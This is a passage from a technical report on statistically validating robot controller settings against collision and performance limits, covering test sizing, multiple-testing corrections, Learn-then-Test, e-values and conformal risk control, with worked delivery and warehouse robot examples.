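The sum is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer collisions at a true rate of ε. For the 0.1% ceiling and β = 0.05 it gives these plans:

| Serious collisions allowed | Deliveries needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% |
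| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 93% |

The first collision adds 1,747 deliveries to the required test length, and each later one adds somewhat fewer. A setting whose collision rate is close to the ceiling is still unlikely to pass a test of any practical length, so a rough estimate from the pilot of how good the settings are is useful.

The engineer has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 deliveries, sees one collision and extends the test to 4,742. A setting exactly at the ceiling then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the usual test therefore must not be extended, and a failed system needs a new test. Sequential tests avoid the problem by setting rules in advance for stopping at any point, but they seldom reduce the minimum number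 of deliveries needed to pass. For a 1% chance of wrong acceptance, the common version can accept a system sooner than the zero-event test only if it also rejects more than 92% of the systems it was designed to accept.

### Episodes that count for less

All these numbers are valid only if the episodes are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials are not independent when they share a setup or an operator, or run one after another without a break. In simulation, the usual cause of dependence is a shared scenario, meaning a fixed arrangement of route, obstacles and pedestrians. If the engineer repeats a scenario with the same random seed, a deterministic simulator produces the same episode again.

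Rerunning old scenarios with new seeds adds less evidence than testing new scenarios. Suppose the robot always has a serious collision in 0.5% of scenarios, perhaps those with a low chain across the pavement, and never in the others. Its true rate is then five times the ceiling. A tester who runs 100 random scenarios 30 times each will get 3,000 clean episodes if none of the scenarios has a chain, which happens 61% of the time. With 3,000 different scenarios, the chance of missing the problem is less than one in a million.

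Most repeated runs of a scenario are neither identical nor fully independent. A common correction divides the number of episodes by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same scenario. With 30 runs per scenario and $\rho = 0.2$, 3,000 episodes are equivalent to about 440 independent ones. Strictly, the correction applies to the precision of an average, and a tester who has seen no collisions can't estimate $\rho$ from them. Using a new scenario for every episode is therefore simpler.

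Reusing the same scenarios across settings makes comparisons more precise. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) runs each candidate policy and a reference policy on the same scenarios, so scenarios where both succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference. However, an unrepresentative sample of scenarios will affect the results for every setting.

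Episodes from another network don't count, because networks trained in the same way can behave very differently. Cone and colleagues used one set of rewards to train three networks that differed only in their random seeds, and these alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters.

### Making rare events less rare

Most deliveries are uneventful, so a tester can save effort by concentrating on the others. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the robot in 2% of deliveries, and serious collisions happen only in those deliveries. A ceiling of 0.1% on the serious collision rate across all deliveries then becomes a ceiling of 5% within that 2%, and the tester needs only 59 such deliveries without a serious collision, instead of 2,995 ordinary ones.

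The saving depends on both assumptions. If pedestrians step out in 4% of deliveries, the ceiling on the collision rate in those deliveries is 2.5% and the test needs 119 episodes. If the robot can also hit someone while reversing from a doorway, the 59 episodes don't measure that risk. If the 2% is an estimate, its chance of error adds to the test's. Betschinske and colleagues consider this kind of decomposition mathematically sound but warn that frequencies measured with an earlier system may not hold for a new one.

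Importance sampling is more general. The tester draws difficult situations more often than they occur in use, then multiplies each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, the probability of situation $x$ in use divided by its probability in the test. Only 544 of the first 50,000 encounters in Cone and colleagues' library would have led to a near-collision without avoidance, so they picked a test set of 50,000 that included 25,000 such encounters. To estimate a rate for the original library from this set, a tester would have to weight each of the 25,000 by about 0.022 and each of the others by about 2. A near-collision in the supposedly harmless half would then count about 90 times as much as one in the dangerous half, so a single unforeseen failure can dominate the estimate. The formulas for counting clean episodes also do not apply to weighted results.

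Setting the weights also requires knowing how often each situation occurs in use. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend weighting simulated scenarios by frequency, but they note that breaking down existing crash and driving data to match the intended conditions is not simple.

Extreme value analysis estimates the collision rate from near misses. The tester records the closest approach in every episode, fits a distribution to the smallest distances and extrapolates to zero. Betschinske and colleagues report studies of ordinary driving in which such estimates agreed with traffic statistics after far less driving than the zero-event test needs, but the estimates depended heavily on the measure of closeness. The extrapolation also assumes that the robot behaves in the last few centimetres as it does at larger distances, which is doubtful if it has an emergency stop that acts only at short range.

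### Choosing the settings and conditions

In the pilot, the return at θ = 0 was 52, below the floor of 60, and the collision rate at θ = 0.8 and 1 was well above 2%. The limit probably lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so the engineer tests 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75. The upper values are closely spaced to locate the limit, while the more widely spaced lower values show whether collisions are as rare there as expected. An engineer could also use a statistical model to choose each new setting from the results so far.

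The engineer tests every setting in four operating conditions: dry or wet pavement, each either quiet or crowded. With seven settings and 3,000 deliveries for each combination of setting and condition, that makes 84,000 deliveries. At a quarter of an hour each, they would take 21,000 hours on the street, so these tests run in simulation, and the margins have to account for the difference between simulation and the street. A combination passes if it has no serious collisions, no more than 47 collisions of any kind (the largest number that still rules out a collision rate of 2%), and a high enough return. Testing 28 combinations creates many chances of a wrong acceptance, so the engineer needs to correct for this when judging the results.

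Testing every condition at only one middle speed setting, and every speed setting only in dry, quiet streets, would require fewer tests but might miss the worst combination. This plan would work if wet pavement added the same risk at every speed, but a faster robot needs more distance to stop, and a wet surface lengthens that distance further.

The pilot's deliveries must be left out of the final count. If ten settings each collide in 1% of deliveries, any one of them has a 13% chance of completing 200 deliveries without a collision, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 76%. An engineer who picks the setting with the fewest pilot collisions and then adds its 200 pilot deliveries to the test is therefore likely to underestimate its collision rate. For this reason, *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* makes its final decision on fresh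 scenarios. Cone and colleagues ran their final comparison on the encounters they had used for tuning, so the 61% reduction in near-collisions they report may be somewhat overstated.

### A test grid for a stunt manoeuvre

Chandra Shekar and colleagues crossed settings with conditions on a large scale. Their controller, G-Maneuver, performs a J-turn: the car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and keeps travelling in the same direction. The controller issues fixed commands for each phase. The result depends largely on two thresholds, which this report treats as one setting with two components: the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and how far it has turned when it begins to counter-steer. The controller's developers had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from one starting state.

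Chandra Shekar and colleagues decided what to measure and vary by starting from the physical limits of the manoeuvre. For each limit, they asked how the car could violate it, which measurement would reveal the violation, which control decision would cause it and which condition would make that decision more likely. Tyres, for example, can supply only so much force, and the car exceeds this limit if the controller steers too hard for the available grip. Peak sideways acceleration reveals the violation, and rain makes it more likely, so they included weather in the grid. The other failure modes were turning too far or not far enough, spinning out of control and rolling too much.

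The grid had four values of reverse speed, three of turning angle, four kinds of weather and four waiting times between placing the car in the scene and starting. To check the test itself, the grid also included two variables that should have made no difference, day or night and how long the simulation continued afterwards. Each of the 1,152 combinations ran once. A run passed if the car turned between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller was active and had nearly stopped rotating and sliding when the controller handed back control. The training objective did not include the second requirement.

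Only 195 runs (16.9%) passed. This rate does not apply to any real place, because the grid weights fog and clear weather equally and includes thresholds that nobody would choose. A more useful result is that six of the twelve threshold pairs never passed.

| Reverse speed | Result at turning angles of 75°, 90° and 105° |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 43.8% pass at 75°, none at the others |
| 10 m/s | between 37.5% and 56.2% pass at every angle |
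| 14 m/s | 12.5% pass at 75°, none at the others |
| 18 m/s | 2.1% pass at 75°, none at the others |

Counter-steering later helps at 10 m/s but prevents the car from completing the turn at 6 m/s. Varying the angle only at 6 m/s would rule out 90° and 105°, although both work at 10 m/s, so the thresholds can't be tested one at a time. No run passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after placement, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Runs in rain did slightly better than runs in clear weather. Runs in fog did much worse, but those cars were already rolling at the start, so the fog may not be the cause.

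The 96 runs for each threshold pair give little more evidence than 16 would, because they are 16 combinations of weather and waiting time, each repeated six times with changes that made almost no difference. The pass rates of 12.5%, 37.5%, 43.8% and 56.2% are 2/16, 6/16, 7/16 and 9/16, as expected if the repeats mostly had the same outcome. If no runs passed, we could be 95% confident that the true pass rate was below 3.1% with 96 independent runs, but only that it was below 17% with 16.

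The acceptance criterion mattered as much as the grid. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had finished. The best pair by that score was 18 m/s with 105 degrees, at 54.2%. That pair never passed the stricter test, because the car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and drifted the rest of the way.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also checked whether fewer runs would have been enough. They replayed a search that starts at the extremes of the grid, repeatedly halves the interval between a pass and a failure, and then explores the neighbours of every pass. It needed 631 of the 1,152 runs and found 181 of the 195 passes. It missed all 14 passes at 14 and 18 m/s, where the 68 runs it sampled all failed.

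## Deciding which tested settings pass

After the tests, the engineer has a collision count and a mean return for each setting. Comparing these figures with the limits is not enough to decide which settings pass, because a setting can stay under the collision ceiling by luck. The more settings the engineer tests, the more likely this is to happen at least once.

A second invented example uses far fewer runs than the delivery robot's 84,000, to keep the arithmetic short. A warehouse robot has one setting, called boldness, that ranges from 0 to 1. The engineer tests five values in 2,000 independent episodes each. An acceptable setting has a collision rate of at most 1% and a mean return of at least 60, and the engineer tolerates a 5% chance of accepting any setting that breaks either limit. Returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 15.

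| Boldness | Collisions in 2,000 episodes | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.10% | 0.31% | 0.42% | 52 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.46% | 0.58% | 61 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.45% | 0.78% | 0.94% | 68 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0.60% | 0.97% | 1.14% | 73 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 1.55% | 2.09% | 2.32% | 76 |

The upper bounds come from the binomial formula used to plan the delivery robot's tests, solved for the collision rate instead of the number of episodes. For $k$ collisions in $N$ episodes, the 95% bound is the rate at which the robot would have $k$ or fewer collisions only 5% of the time. At boldness 0.7 the measured rate is 0.6%, well below the ceiling, but the bound is 0.97%. A thirteenth collision would have raised the bound to 1.03%, over the ceiling.

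The returns are easier to judge. The standard error of a mean over 2,000 episodes is $15/\sqrt{2000}$, or about 0.34, so the mean of 61 at boldness 0.3 is three standard errors above the floor. The robot is clearly too slow at 0.1. The settings 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 therefore pass when each is judged separately at the 95% level.

### Why the best-looking setting is probably flattered

Each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If $K$ bad settings are tested independently and each has a chance δ of passing, at least one passes with probability $1-(1-\delta)^K$ (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*). At δ = 0.05, that is 23% for five bad settings and 64% for twenty.

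Picking the setting with the lowest collision count makes this worse, so the delivery robot's pilot runs had to be left out of its final count. If ten settings all have a true collision rate of 1.2% and are tested for 2,000 episodes each, the lowest count will typically be 16 or 17. That is a measured rate of about 0.8%, which is under the ceiling.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measures this effect for models such as image and text classifiers. A configuration is chosen twice, once using the test data and once using separate validation data, and the two choices are compared by their accuracy on the test data. The difference is the part of the score that comes from using the test data to choose the configuration.

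The effect can be large enough to break a limit. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, studied a learned scheduler that divides a wireless base station's capacity among its users. Each setting was a list of four reward weights, and the average packet delay had to stay within 10 milliseconds. They split the data at random 100 times and each time chose the setting with the lowest measured delay from 256 candidates. In 66% of the splits, the chosen setting's average delay on the held-out data exceeded the limit.

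### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of settings as a set of hypothesis tests. The engineer starts from the assumption that every setting is unacceptable, which is its null hypothesis, and accepts a setting only if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough. The procedure has three steps:

1. List the settings to test and write down the null hypothesis for each, here "the collision rate is above 1% or the mean return is below 60".
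2. Compute a p-value for each setting. This is the largest probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting results at least as good as the measured ones.
3. Accept settings by a rule that keeps the chance of any wrong acceptance, over the whole list, at or below 5%.

The probability that every accepted setting meets the limits is then at least 95%. The operator can choose any of them, such as the one with the highest measured return. The engineer can use the same test data for that choice without losing the guarantee on the limits, although the chosen setting's measured return may overstate its true return. The method does not assume that collisions rise steadily with boldness, so it also works for controllers whose response reverses in the middle of the range.

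For collisions, the p-value is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer collisions in 2,000 episodes if the true rate is exactly 1%. Farzaneh and Simeone show that it is also the smallest error level at which the upper bound drops to the ceiling, so it carries the same information as the upper bounds. At boldness 0.7, the p-value is 0.038, so the 95% bound is below 1% and the 99% bound is above 1%. For the return, the engineer can calculate the p-value using the normal distribution, which is accurate enough for a mean over 2,000 episodes.

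Each setting now has two p-values, one for each limit, and the engineer uses the larger one. An unacceptable setting breaks at least one limit, and the p-value for that limit is below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. The larger p-value can't be below 0.05 more often than that, so the engineer doesn't need to split the 5% between the criteria.

| Boldness | p-value, collisions | p-value, return | Larger p-value |
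|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | below 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 0.5 | 0.0048 | below 0.0001 | 0.0048 |
| 0.7 | 0.038 | below 0.0001 | 0.038 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | below 0.0001 | 0.99 |

Testing a setting against only one of two limits gives no assurance that it meets the other. In another experiment with the scheduler, Farzaneh and Simeone set delay limits for two classes of user. When they tested only one class's limit, the chosen weighting broke the other limit in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which limit they left untested.

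The choice of p-value formula matters a great deal when collisions are rare. Many applications of Learn-then-Test use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1 and gives $p = \exp(-2N(\alpha-\hat c)^2)$ for a measured rate $\hat c$ below the ceiling α. With 2,000 episodes and a ceiling of 1%, this p-value is 0.67 even if the robot never collides, so no setting could pass. Reaching 0.05 takes 14,979 collision-free episodes with Hoeffding's formula and 299 with the binomial formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter general bound, which gives p-values of 0.013 at boldness 0.5 and 0.10 at boldness 0.7. A plain count of collisions has an exact binomial p-value, so there is no reason to use a general bound for it.

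Learn-then-Test can also accept no setting, which accounts for much of its success in experiments. On the scheduler with one limit, the delay of its chosen weighting never exceeded 10 milliseconds in the 100 splits, whereas picking the weighting with the lowest measured delay exceeded that limit in 66% of them. But a lower measured delay also means a lower p-value there, so whenever the test accepted any weighting, it also accepted the one with the lowest measured delay. Its advantage must therefore come mostly from the runs in which it accepted none. In those runs, the engineer learns that the data are too few or the settings too poor, which is useful, but still has no setting to give the operator.

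### Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing

The simplest rule for the third step is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of settings. With five settings the threshold is 0.01, and the settings 0.3 and 0.5 pass. The five error chances, each at most 1%, add up to at most 5%, so the limit holds whether or not the tests are independent. This is useful to a tester who runs every setting on the same scenarios, because the results are then correlated.

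Bonferroni becomes very strict on a long list. With 100 settings the threshold is 0.0005, and none of the five would pass on the same results. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.038 is above 0.05/3, so the same two settings pass.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 0.05 among the settings. The engineer orders the settings before seeing the test data, compares each setting's p-value in turn with the full 0.05, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if it accepts the first bad one in the order, so the chance of accepting any bad setting is at most 5%.

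The warehouse robot's pilot runs showed low returns at the cautious end and many collisions at the bold end, so the engineer starts in the middle and tests the settings in the order 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1. The first three pass, 0.9 fails, and testing stops. The accepted settings are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, one more than with Bonferroni. If the engineer had started with the most cautious setting and worked upwards, 0.1 would have failed on return, testing would have stopped, and no setting would have been accepted. Both orders keep the chance of a wrong acceptance at 5%.

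*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the testing order must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. An engineer who sorts the settings by their final p-values and then tests them in that order accepts every setting with a p-value below 0.05, just as if no correction had been made.

If the pilot leaves doubt about the testing order, the engineer can use several starting points and divide the 5% among them, as Angelopoulos and colleagues allow. Suppose the engineer starts at both 0.1 and 0.5, moves upwards from each, and uses a threshold of 0.025. Setting 0.1 fails, 0.5 passes and 0.7 fails, so 0.5 is the only setting that passes.

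They also describe sequential graphical testing, in which a setting's share of the 5% moves to other settings once it passes. This suits a controller that fails at both ends of its range. For example, the engineer assigns the whole 5% to boldness 0.5. When 0.5 passes, half goes to 0.3 and half to 0.7. Setting 0.3 passes at 2.5%, and its share moves to 0.7, which then passes at the full 5%. If 0.3 had failed, 0.7 would still have been tested at 2.5%, whereas fixed-order testing would have stopped. The engineer must specify these transfers in advance too.

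The delivery robot has seven settings, and each passes only if it meets its ceilings in all four operating conditions. The engineer can therefore take each setting's largest p-value over all conditions and criteria, and correct for seven settings instead of 28 combinations. With Bonferroni, a setting without serious collisions still needs 4,940 deliveries in each condition, while the planned 3,000 are enough in a fixed sequence. If the engineer wants to accept some settings for dry pavements only, each combination is a separate decision, and the engineer must correct for all 28.

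Some methods control a weaker quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad settings among the accepted ones. Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, note that requiring that no bad setting be accepted can leave the accepted set empty, and that the weaker criterion is often preferred in genetics and online advertising. It's a doubtful choice for an operating envelope, because if one of twenty accepted settings is bad, it is likely to be one of the most aggressive, and an operator in a hurry may use that setting all day.

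### Pareto Testing

Settings with several components make the list much longer. If the warehouse robot had separate values for speed, following distance and braking, with ten levels each, there would be 1,000 combinations with no obvious order. Calibrating one component at a time does not solve this. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose *CARE* system marks possible errors in machine-written medical summaries, show that adding an uncalibrated second threshold to a correctly set first one can break the guarantee.

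Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, shorten the list with part of the data and test on the rest:

1. Divide the episodes at random into two parts.
2. On one part, measure every objective for every setting and discard the dominated settings. A setting is dominated if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The remaining settings form the Pareto front.
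3. Compute each remaining setting's larger p-value from the same part, and put the settings in order from the smallest to the largest.
4. Run a fixed-sequence test in that order on the other part.
5. Choose among the accepted settings by whatever objective has no limit, such as energy use.

The order is valid because it comes from episodes that are not used in the test. In the delivery robot's pilot, for example, the fastest pace had more collisions and a lower return than the next fastest, so the procedure would discard it in step 2.

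Testing on only part of the data makes a safe setting less likely to pass. If the engineer keeps only 1,000 of the 2,000 episodes at boldness 0.7 for the test, and six of the twelve collisions fall in them, the p-value rises from 0.038 to 0.13 and the setting fails. With five settings, the existing pilot already serves the purpose of steps 2 and 3, so the engineer doesn't need to give up any test data. With 1,000 settings, giving up data may weaken the test much less than a Bonferroni correction would, since the correction would lower the threshold to 0.00005.

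Pareto Testing also has a slightly different purpose, since it looks for a few efficient settings, while an envelope should contain every setting the operator might reasonably want. It doesn't test dominated settings, even though they can be safe.

Even the front can contain many useless settings. In a follow-up, *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023) point out that Pareto Testing maps the whole front but tests only a small part of it. They use the limits and the number of test episodes to define a region where settings are likely to be both acceptable and efficient, and search only there. This helps most when each new setting takes substantial resources to try.

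### E-values and stopping early

All the p-values so far, like the delivery robot's test plans, require the engineer to fix the number of episodes in advance. With e-values, an alternative measure of evidence, the engineer can check the results every day and stop as soon as a setting passes.

*Conformal Calibration* (2025), an article on wireless systems, explains them with a roulette wheel: if a gambler can make money at it on average, the wheel isn't fair. In the robot's case, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the collision rate is above the ceiling α. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and after each episode multiplies it by

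$$1+\mu(\alpha-L),$$

where $L$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and μ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is α or more, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The engineer can therefore check after every episode and accept the setting when the wealth reaches 20. With a Bonferroni correction for five settings, the threshold is 100. For two criteria, the engineer keeps a separate wealth for each and uses the smaller.

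With a ceiling of 1% and μ = 0.5, a clean episode multiplies the wealth by 1.005 and a collision multiplies it by 0.505. The wealth reaches 20 after 601 episodes if there are no collisions, and each collision adds about 137 more. With a larger bet, the wealth grows faster but falls further at each collision. With the largest possible bet, it reaches 20 after 299 clean episodes, the same number as the ordinary zero-collision test requires, but a single collision reduces the wealth to zero.

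The freedom to stop early reduces the test's power somewhat. With μ = 0.5, the collision results at boldness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give final wealths of about 1,370, 44 and 5.6. Boldness 0.7 passed the binomial test at the 5% level, but its final wealth is well below the 20 needed to pass here. Even the best constant bet, chosen with hindsight, would have reached only 6.6. An engineer who will run all 2,000 episodes anyway does better with binomial p-values.

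Zecchin and colleagues use e-values to decide during the test which setting to run next. In each round, their adaptive Learn-then-Test chooses one or more settings, updates their wealths and accepts any whose wealth has passed the threshold. It stops when it has accepted enough settings or used up its budget. One selection rule usually picks the unaccepted setting with the most wealth, and otherwise picks a random one. A bad rule wastes episodes, but the guarantee holds however the procedure picks its settings.

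Farzaneh and Simeone tested this procedure on the wireless scheduler with 20 weightings and up to 2,000 rounds, simulating one episode per round. They allowed a 10% chance of wrongly accepting at least one setting and averaged the results over 200 runs. When the procedure picked the setting with the most evidence in its favor three times in four, it needed about 335 rounds to find half as many acceptable settings as purely random picking found in all 2,000. It needed about 150 rounds under the weaker false discovery criterion.

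Those figures do not carry over to rare collisions. Every scheduler episode yields an average delay, which is informative about the setting, and the limit lies in the middle of the scale. A collision-free robot episode under a 1% ceiling can raise the wealth by at most about 1%. Random picking is also a weak baseline, and the experiment does not include a comparison with a well-ordered fixed sequence. Adaptive testing should still save many episodes on clearly bad settings, because their wealth soon shrinks and the procedure then rarely tests them.

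### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a different kind of guarantee. It assumes that the settings form a scale from cautious to bold and picks the boldest one that satisfies

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,\hat c(\theta)+\frac{1}{N+1}\le\alpha ,$$

where $\hat c(\theta)$ is the measured collision rate in $N$ episodes. In other words, the engineer adds one imaginary collision and one imaginary episode to the record and compares the resulting rate with the ceiling. For boldness 0.7 this gives 13/2001, or 0.65%, which passes. For 0.9 it gives 1.6%, which fails. The formula deals only with collisions, so the return needs a check of its own.

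The imaginary collision stands for the next episode, whose outcome is not yet known. If the engineer knew it, it would be enough to choose the boldest setting with an average of at most α over all $N+1$ episodes, provided that the test episodes and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. This is because the next episode would then be no more likely than the others to have a collision. Since its outcome is unknown, the rule counts it as a collision and may choose a more cautious setting than necessary. The extra caution does not increase the risk as long as more caution never causes a collision.

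The guarantee holds on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this average is taken over both the calibration data and the next case. Suppose half of the engineers who follow the rule end up with a setting that collides in 0.5% of episodes, and the other half with one that collides in 1.5%. The average is 1%, so the guarantee holds even though half of the robots exceed the ceiling. This makes the rule more lenient than the binomial test at the 5% level, which allows at most 12 collisions in 2,000 episodes. The rule would accept a setting with 19, whose 95% upper bound is 1.39%.

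The requirement that caution never hurts applies to each episode, not just to the average. If a robot avoids a collision at one setting, it must also avoid one at every more cautious setting in the same scenario. A warehouse robot can easily violate this, since it may clear a crossing before a forklift arrives at a bold setting but meet the forklift there at a more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the true risk can exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount. One repair is to count an episode as a collision at a given setting if the robot collided at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but is too pessimistic if robots often collide at cautious settings in scenarios where bolder ones are safe. Newer conformal methods for non-monotone losses try to avoid this problem.

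There must also be a setting that is certain to meet the limit. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which builds controllers from requirements in ordinary language, assumes that its most conservative parameter keeps the loss within the limit in every case. Boldness 0.1 would not qualify because the robot collided twice at that setting, so the engineer would have to add "do not run" to the scale.

The condition is easiest to meet when the setting is a filter on individual actions. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds such a filter for software agents that operate a mobile phone. An agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some text, and a separate model scores the risk of that action between 0 and 1. The phone carries out the action if the score is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise another model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting. An action counts as a loss if it is harmful and the phone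 carries it out. Raising τ only lets more actions through, so the loss can never fall, and conformal risk control picks the highest τ that satisfies the formula. With 1,075 calibration actions and a limit of 5%, up to 52 of those actions may be harmful ones that get through.

The limit applies to harmful actions that pass the filter as a share of all proposed actions, so their share of the actions carried out can be higher. If the filter blocks half of 1,000 proposals and lets ten harmful ones through, those ten are 1% of the proposals but 2% of the actions carried out. Feng and colleagues' claim that a 1% limit means no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average therefore does not follow.

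On 150 deliberately harmful tasks, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37%. AutoGLM, an agent without the filter, had a rate of only 3.58%, so a harm rate under 5% is weak evidence that the calibration was needed. CORA's advantage was clearer in the timing of its interventions. It achieved the goal in 80% of these tasks, compared with 44% for AutoGLM, but its rate of unnecessary interruptions was 19%, compared with 0.42% on 150 harmless tasks.

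### Choosing a method

For a handful of settings and no reliable pilot, few methods do better than Bonferroni or Holm's procedure. If the pilot shows where the good settings are, a fixed sequence accepts more of them from the same episodes, and the graphical version is better when the controller can fail at both ends of the range. Pareto Testing is worth the loss of data when there are hundreds of combinations and the operator needs only a few good ones. Adaptive testing is better suited to a real robot, whose episodes are slow and may damage it, than to a simulator that can run thousands of episodes overnight.

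Conformal risk control suits a single threshold if the risk is monotone in that threshold by construction and a limit on the average risk across calibrations is acceptable. Such a limit may be enough for a company that recalibrates hundreds of machines separately. An engineer who calibrates once and uses the envelope for a year should prefer a method whose limit holds with high probability, because the risk from that one calibration may be above the average.

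Bedi and colleagues use both kinds of guarantee in one system, CARE. It flags unsupported sentences in a summary with a single threshold, which they calibrate with conformal risk control because flagging more sentences can only reduce the number missed. To find omissions, CARE needs two thresholds, which they choose from 441 pairs by fixed-sequence testing at 95% confidence. The risk limit was 15% in both cases. Over five datasets, the average risk on held-out documents was between 5.7% and 12.8% for the conformal threshold and between 2.0% and 10.4% for the pairs. Bedi and colleagues attribute the wide margin below the limit for omissions to the stronger guarantee. That guarantee gives doctors more text to review, but the figures are only a rough guide to how much more because the two risks measure different errors.

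The engineer has to choose both the criteria and the method before seeing the test results. With the warehouse robot's data, Bonferroni accepts two settings, testing in one fixed order accepts three, and testing in another accepts none. If the engineer tries all of them and keeps the longest list, the 5% limit on wrong acceptances no longer holds. In this case the engineer had written down the order starting at 0.5, so 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 pass, with 0.7 passing by a margin of one collision.

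## Judging settings between the tested ones

The warehouse robot passed its tests at boldness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the operator now wants to run it at 0.8, which nobody has tested. The measured collision rate was 0.60% at 0.7 and 1.55% at 0.9. A straight line between these points gives 1.08% at 0.8, which is over the 1% ceiling. If the rate instead grows by a constant factor per step, a straight line through the logarithms gives $\sqrt{0.60 \times 1.55}$, or 0.96%, which is under the ceiling. Both curves fit the two measurements, so whether 0.8 passes depends on which curve is used.

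The engineer could avoid the question by replacing the dial with a switch that has only the three tested positions. Keeping a continuous dial requires an assumption about how collisions and return behave between the tested settings, and how much of the untested range the engineer can allow depends on how strong that assumption is.

### If collisions and return only rise

Suppose that neither the true collision rate nor the true expected return ever falls as boldness rises. Then every setting θ between 0.3 and 0.7 satisfies

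$$c(\theta) \le c(0.7) \le 1\% \quad\text{and}\quad R(\theta) \ge R(0.3) \ge 60,$$

so the tests at the two ends cover the whole interval. Adding the untested settings costs no confidence. The interval can contain a bad setting only if 0.7 breaks the ceiling or 0.3 breaks the floor, and the fixed-sequence test already keeps the chance of wrongly accepting either one at 5% or less. The assumption does not settle the case of 0.8, because it only places the rate there somewhere between the rates at 0.7 and 0.9.

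The same argument saves even more tests when the setting has several components. Suppose collisions and return both rise with speed and with braking delay. For a rectangle of settings, the engineer can test the collision ceiling at the highest speed and longest delay, and the return floor at the lowest speed and shortest delay. If both tests pass, every setting in the rectangle meets both limits.

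The measured rates and returns rise at every step, but this is only weak evidence that they also rise between the tested settings, because a bump in the collision rate at 0.6 would leave all five results unchanged. An argument from the controller's design is better evidence, if there is one. For example, if a controller exactly maximises return minus a weighted cost, its return and cost never reverse direction as the weight increases, though Chehade and colleagues found reversals that show a real controller can depart from this.

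The engineer can also look for bumps directly by running 100 episodes at each of twenty intermediate values, which takes as many episodes as one full test. If the collision rate at a value is 5%, the robot will have four or more collisions in its 100 episodes about three times in four. If the rate is 0.6%, this will happen only about once in 300 times. This search finds large, broad bumps but misses small or narrow ones.

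### If only the steepness has a limit

A weaker assumption is that the collision rate cannot change too quickly. Let $L$ be the largest possible change in the rate per unit of boldness. (Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz continuous, and $L$ its Lipschitz constant.) If the upper confidence bound at a tested setting $\theta_0$ is $u$, then

$$c(\theta) \le u + L\,|\theta-\theta_0| ,$$

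and the rate stays under the ceiling α up to a distance of $(\alpha-u)/L$ from the tested setting.

The steepest slope in the warehouse data is the one between 0.7 and 0.9, where the rate rises by 0.95 percentage points over 0.2 units of boldness, or 4.75 points per unit. With this value for $L$, the 95% bounds give the following reach:

| Boldness | 95% upper bound | Room below the ceiling | Reach on either side |
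|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.457% | 0.543 points | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.784% | 0.216 points | 0.045 |
| 0.7 | 0.970% | 0.030 points | 0.006 |

For collisions, the test at 0.5 therefore covers settings from about 0.455 to 0.545, and no test covers those from there up to 0.694. The floor on return must be checked the same way. The steepest observed slope in return is 45 per unit, and the mean return at 0.3 is so close to the floor that the test there covers only about 0.01 on either side. Less than half of the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 qualifies, whereas all of it qualified under the assumption of a steady rise.

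Even this is generous. Using 99% bounds to allow for five settings shrinks the reach at 0.5 to 0.013, and the test at 0.7 then covers nothing. More episodes would help, but even if the engineer knew that the rate at 0.5 was exactly 0.45%, the reach would be only 0.116.

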